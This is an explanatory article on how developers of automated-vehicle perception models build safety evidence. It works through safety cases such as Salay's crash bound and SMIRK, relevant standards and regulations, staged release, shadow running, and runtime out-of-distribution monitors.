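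A validation result also applies only to the model used to obtain it. On the same rendered frames, BEVFormer's score fell by 24 per cent and FCOS3D's by 58 per cent. Retraining a model may change how much its score falls, so the developer has to repeat at least part of the comparison with real data.

A pedestrian missed in simulation is easier to use as evidence than one detected, because engineers can stage many of the scenes on a test track with a dummy and see whether the model fails to detect it there too. They don't need to show that the simulator is realistic in general. A thousand simulated drives through smoke without a missed pedestrian support a claim about the road only if real smoke is no harder than simulated smoke for that version of the model.

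## Safety cases, standards and monitoring after release

A developer deciding on a release may have a thousand clean simulated drives, several thousand labelled frames and the record of an earlier version, each covering a different part of the ODD. A safety case combines such results into a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Narrower claims support the broad claim at the top, and evidence such as a measured miss rate directly supports the narrowest claims.

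### From missed frames to crashes

Salay and colleagues worked one branch of such an argument through to a number. Their car has a speed limit of 40 km/h and uses PointPillars, a lidar detector. The hazard is that the car approaches a stationary vehicle, loses track of it and stops braking. The crash rate is at most

P(approach) × P(too many misses | approach) × P(crash | too many misses).

Only the middle factor depends on the detector. For the first, they assumed a stationary vehicle at every intersection, with intersections 500 metres apart. They set the last factor to 1, which assumes that every such lapse ends in a crash.

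"Too many" means at least 14 missed frames. The detector processes ten frames a second, and calculations and simulation showed that a braking gap of about half a second, or five frames, could cause a collision. The tracking software drops the vehicle only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so the total is nine plus five, or 14. The longest approach lasts 55 frames.

Salay and colleagues estimated the miss rate per frame using KITTI frames that showed a car ahead. They counted a scene as crowded if it had more than ten objects within 40 metres.

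| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Observed miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| 99% upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Approaches with 14 or more misses, at that bound | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Upper bound on share of scenes | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to the total | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

The detector did slightly better in crowded scenes, but the developer can claim less about them, because three misses in 67 frames are compatible with a much higher miss rate. Raising the miss rate per frame from 6.7 to 11 per cent makes 14 misses in one approach about 180 times as likely, so crowded scenes account for 89 per cent of the final bound, although they make up at most 4.3 per cent of the driving. With about 590 crowded frames and the same observed miss rate, the upper bound on their miss rate would also be 6.7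 per cent.

The paper's upper bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame amounts to one crash every 10,000 intersections, or about 5,000 kilometres. The true rate for this academic detector may be far lower, but these frames can't support a stronger claim.

Even this bound is too optimistic, because Salay and colleagues used a normal approximation, which is inaccurate with only three misses. An exact binomial calculation gives an upper bound of about 15.4 per cent for crowded scenes. This raises the final figure about sixteenfold, to roughly one crash every 320 kilometres.

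They also treated misses in successive frames as independent, but acknowledge that this fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss repeatedly. If the detector misses one in every 1,000 stationary vehicles in every frame, that alone adds 100 crashes per 100,000 approaches, ten times the original total.

The safety case is still useful because it shows that the next labels should come from crowded scenes. After retraining the detector, the developer has to remeasure only the miss rates and can keep the rest of the argument. The other assumptions can also be challenged. For example, the share of crowded scenes comes from KITTI, so it applies only to an ODD like summer days in Karlsruhe.

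A full safety case also needs an allowance for hazards that nobody has listed. Salay and colleagues suggest basing it on an American catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 per cent of reported light-vehicle crashes. The remaining 0.6 per cent would be the starting point, provided that automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. They did not set a value for the allowance in their example.

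### Braking for one pedestrian at a time

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. They kept the ODD very small so that they could finish the argument. It covers a single-lane road through open fields in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

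SMIRK's radar reports an object once the car would hit it within 4 seconds, which is about 78 metres away at the top speed of 70 km/h. A camera-based detector then checks whether the object is a pedestrian. Within 80 metres, the detector must be 93 per cent accurate and raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 images. Within 50 metres, it must miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians. In 99 per cent of five-frame sequences, it must detect the pedestrian in at least four frames.

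The rule for sequences is the strictest. It allows a detector to miss two or more frames out of five in only 1 per cent of sequences. A detector that missed 7 per cent of frames independently would do so in about 4 per cent of sequences. If it missed each pedestrian in either all five frames or none, the figure would be 7 per cent.

The 93 per cent figure comes from a worked example in AMLAS, a published method for building safety cases for machine learning. Borg and colleagues checked that SMIRK could meet it, but they did not derive the figure from an acceptable rate of injury. A developer can therefore satisfy every requirement in a safety case without knowing how many people the system would injure.

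The test data are circular in a similar way. The developers defined the pedestrians in the ODD from the simulator's catalogue of eight human figures, which included one boy and one male construction worker. They then generated 4,928 scenarios with different speeds, crossing angles and distances. These scenarios cover the pedestrians in the ODD by construction, but eight people would be a tiny sample of those on a real road, however many times each one crossed. The requirements also leave out anyone sitting or lying down.

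### What standards and regulators require

A safety case for a commercial car has to satisfy outside rules as well as the developer. The main documents differ in legal force and in how much they specify.

| Document | Legal force | Requirement on testing | Number for perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | Show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, then monitor the system in use | None |
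| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Analyse gaps in the data and link data requirements to safety requirements | None |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Justify the data and measurements in a safety case | None |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding for approval of fully automated vehicles | Show safety across the ODD against acceptance criteria that the manufacturer defines | None, but an indicative death rate for the whole vehicle |
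| UN Regulation No. 157 | Binding where countries apply it, for automated lane keeping | Pass an audit and physical tests | A minimum forward detection range, but no miss rate |
| US federal policy | New competency standards still in preparation in July 2026 | No federal competency test yet | None |

The EU's indicative figure is one death per 10 million hours of operation. To demonstrate this directly with 95 per cent confidence, a manufacturer would need 30 million hours of driving without a death, by the zero-failure bound. The regulation doesn't convert the figure into a permitted miss rate for pedestrians, so the manufacturer has to make that part of the argument. The UN rule requires a forward detection range of at least 46 metres for systems that operate at up to 60 km/h, but a detector can have that range and still miss some of the people within it.

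ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component breaking, such as a detector failing to recognise a new road sign. Abrecht and colleagues explain that its clause 11 requires developers to validate the remaining risk from unknown scenarios, and that clause 13 requires monitoring during operation to check the earlier estimate and find new risks. Developers can't list the unknown scenarios in advance, so they can't show directly that a test set represents them.

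ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a report for the British standards body BSI, applies it to a hypothetical detector for British stop signs. A safety analysis sets a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. The developer uses this limit and the car's braking distance to derive a requirement to detect a sign in 95 per cent of frames within 80 metres, and then a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

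A model could meet the 95 per cent requirement by finding 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never finding the twentieth. Whether that is acceptable depends on the original limit per 1,000 miles, but the percentage of frames doesn't show whether the model meets that limit.

One data requirement in the example is that images be "sufficiently representative" of those from the car's camera. The developer uses about 52,000 images taken in Germany with a different camera, argues that the two cameras perform comparably, and removes signs that do not occur in Britain. Hawkins uses this to illustrate the process, but it also shows how much the process depends on the developer's judgement.

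The data must also include every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels in the example allow up to 1,728 combinations, or about 74,000 cases across the dataset's 43 classes of sign, which is more than the number of images. The developer fills gaps with synthetic fog, glare and rain, so part of the evidence depends on how realistic these effects are.

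Abbaspour and colleagues describe existing standards as high-level guidance and propose measurable dataset requirements to supplement them. These requirements would make developers' claims easier to compare. But without a common test set or a required miss rate, each developer still decides when its data are good enough.

American regulators mostly act after release. NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that the agency aimed to finalise competency standards before President Trump's term ends (TTNews, *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*). Until then, NHTSA deals with individual incidents through recalls and enforcement.

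### A smaller domain and a slower release

If the evidence for one condition is too weak, the developer can leave it out of the ODD. Suppose rainy nights account for 3 per cent of pedestrians and a fifth of the pedestrians the model misses. A taxi service that stops on rainy nights avoids those misses and loses few trips. ISO/PAS 8800 supports this approach, because it requires the perception model's developer to tell the team responsible for the whole vehicle about any part of the input space where the model does not meet its requirements.

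A restriction works only if the car can recognise the condition in time. Darkness is easy to predict, and a map can exclude particular roads, but rain may start halfway through a trip. Excluding crowded streets would remove most of the crash risk that Salay and colleagues calculated. However, they define a crowded street by the number of objects near the car, and a detector that misses objects would undercount them.

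In a staged release, a few cars receive the new model first. If a hidden fault causes one dangerous event every 100,000 kilometres, fifty cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day would have one every ten days on average. A fleet of 3,000 would have six a day, so a full release could cause dozens of events before the developer found the fault.

A first stage with no events provides only limited evidence. If the 50 cars drive 300,000 kilometres in 30 days without an event, this supports a claim of less than one event per 100,000 kilometres at 95 per cent confidence. The claim applies only to the conditions in which those cars drove. A trial in July, for example, may include no school buses.

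### Running the new model without control

Shadow running tests a new model on the road before it can affect the car. The old model continues to guide the car while the new one processes the same sensor data, and the software saves frames on which they disagree. This tests the new model on the mix of roads and weather that the fleet actually encounters.

Labellers can compare the new model with the old one by checking only the frames where the two disagree. Suppose they do this over a million encounters with pedestrians and find 400 pedestrians whom only the new model missed and 900 whom only the old one missed. The new model therefore missed 500 fewer, which lowers the miss rate by 0.05 percentage points. Pedestrians whom both models missed do not affect this difference, because they add equally to both totals.

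Pedestrians that both models miss still count towards each model's miss rate. If both models missed another 2,000 pedestrians, the new model's miss rate is 0.24 per cent. If there were no shared misses, it is 0.04 per cent. The disagreements between the models are the same in both cases, so shadow running is good evidence that a new model is better than the old one but weak evidence that either is safe. The developer also needs people to search a random sample of frames for pedestrians that both models missed.

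Once the new model takes control, the developer can monitor indicators that need no labels. One is how often the car first detects a pedestrian less than 20 metres away on an open road, where it should have detected them earlier. This count omits pedestrians the car never detects. If a fleet normally records 400 such cases a week, chance alone will rarely take the count above 440, so a rise to 480 deserves investigation. If it normally records 4, the count has to double before the developer can distinguish a fault from chance.

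UL 4600 calls such measures safety performance indicators and links them to claims in the safety case. In the example of the stationary vehicle, the developer claimed that at most 4.3 per cent of scenes are crowded. If 8 per cent of the scenes the fleet records are crowded, that claim is wrong, and the developer has to recalculate the crash bound even if no car has crashed.

### Rejecting unfamiliar input

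A runtime monitor, such as Tesla's warning for blinded cameras, checks the perception model's input during the drive. If it flags the input as too unusual or too poor for the model, the car slows down, stops or warns its driver.

*Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2023) measured how many errors a monitor can avoid and how much output it has to reject. The study tested three networks that assign a class to each pixel, all trained on the clear daytime images of Cityscapes.

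For each pixel, a network gives a list of 19 scores, o, one for each class. The researchers took pixels that the network had classified correctly in training and calculated the mean μ and covariance matrix S of these lists for each class. The monitor then measures how unusual a new pixel is for its predicted class:

distance = √((o − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (o − μ)).

The method rejects pixels whose distance exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold should remove more errors but also removes more correct predictions. Henriksson and colleagues define risk as one minus the intersection over union of the remaining pixels, and coverage as the share of labelled pixels that keep a prediction. Their example safety requirement is a risk of at most 15 per cent with a coverage of at least 50 per cent.

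| Test images | Intersection over union before rejection | Coverage at 15% risk: PSPNet | Coverage: DeepLab with MobileNet | Coverage: DeepLab with ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 80–82% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation | 71–75% | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 53–69% | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 47–57% | 0.08% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
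| BDD100K, Israel | 42–57% | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.07% |

On KITTI-360, which comes from Karlsruhe and uses similar labels, two of the networks met the requirement after the monitor rejected 7 to 14 per cent of pixels. On the American dataset BDD100K, the monitor had to reject more than 99 per cent. The best network would have needed a permitted risk of almost 29 per cent to keep half the BDD100K pixels.

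The monitor was also worse at recognising errors on unfamiliar images. Henriksson and colleagues scored how well it separated correct pixels from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores were 0.88 to 0.89 on the Cityscapes validation images but 0.54 to 0.73 on BDD100K. On several datasets, a stricter threshold increased PSPNet's risk because the monitor removed correct pixels before wrong ones.

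These results partly reflect differences in cameras and labelling rules, so they do not isolate the effect of a new country. But they are also optimistic, because the researchers adjusted the thresholds to each image's own range of distances, which a car can't do while driving.

The share of pixels a monitor accepts also does not determine how much driving it allows, because the effect of a rejected pixel depends on where it is. A car may continue safely if the monitor rejects half the sky, but may have to stop if it rejects a small patch of road ahead. To calculate how much driving the monitor would prevent, the developer needs a rule for how the car responds to rejected pixels.

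An invented example shows how a monitor can reduce missed pedestrians but also rule out some ordinary driving. Suppose the model misses 20 per cent of pedestrians in the worst 1 per cent of driving conditions and 1 per cent elsewhere, and pedestrians are equally common in both. The overall miss rate is 1.19 per cent. A monitor flags 90 per cent of driving in the worst conditions and, wrongly, 5 per cent of the rest. If the car doesn't drive when the monitor flags the conditions, it loses 5.9 per cent of its driving, and the miss rate in what remains is 1.02 per cent. About 85 per cent of the lost driving would have been in ordinary conditions, because these are so much more common that a small false-alarm rate produces most of the alarms.

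When a monitor rejects an input, the car's response also has to be safe. In SMIRK, a monitor called a safety cage rejects objects that do not resemble the training data, so that the car won't brake for a traffic cone. But if it rejects a pedestrian in unusual clothes, the car won't brake for that person either. SMIRK is designed on the assumption that a driver is still watching. A driverless car could treat rejected objects as obstacles, but it would brake unnecessarily more often.

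### Testing the monitor

Adding a monitor does not seem to solve the problem of scarce test data, because the monitor must be tested too. A developer with too few recordings of smoke to test the detector also has too few to show that the monitor recognises smoke.

Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, provide some support for this objection. They report that fully supervised methods for detecting a covariate shift need labelled examples of the shift, and that standard methods for finding unfamiliar objects do badly when only the appearance of the images changes. They also use a known result that limits any monitor that judges single images. With equal numbers of normal and shifted images, its lowest possible error rate is

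½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If TV is 0.2, even a perfect monitor is wrong about 40 per cent of the images. Light mist may therefore be impossible to detect reliably from one frame, although a car can combine evidence from many.

A monitor has a simpler task than the detector because it only has to decide whether there is dense smoke, not find every person in it. One label can cover a whole recording, so nobody has to draw boxes around people who are barely visible. A monitor can also be useful with a much higher error rate than the detector. Showing that it misses fewer than 1 in 10 smoky scenes takes 29 independent smoky scenes with no misses, whereas showing that a detector misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians takes about 3,000 independent pedestrians with no misses.

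Brightness is even easier to measure, because a monitor can check it directly. The safe limit depends on the network, though, and someone has to find it by testing. When Sikar and Garcez brightened images from a driving game, their steering network reached its limit when the increase was between 40 and 80 steps on a scale of 255.

Gabetni and colleagues also reduce the need for labelled examples of the shift. Their method starts with known normal images and an unlabelled mixture of normal and shifted ones, then gradually sorts the mixture by similarity. They report results comparable to those of fully supervised methods and good transfer between types of shift. Their benchmarks use ImageNet photographs and altered or generated versions of them, so a developer would have to repeat the test on driving data. The unlabelled mixture must also contain the shift, so a fleet that has never driven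 through smoke can't provide the images needed to detect it this way.

The reply is convincing for conditions that a developer can name and stage, such as fog, darkness or a dirty lens, but weaker for a rare object in an ordinary scene. A person lying on a dry road at noon changes only a small part of the image, so a monitor that scores the whole frame may not flag it. If the detector also misses the person, nothing triggers the car to slow down.
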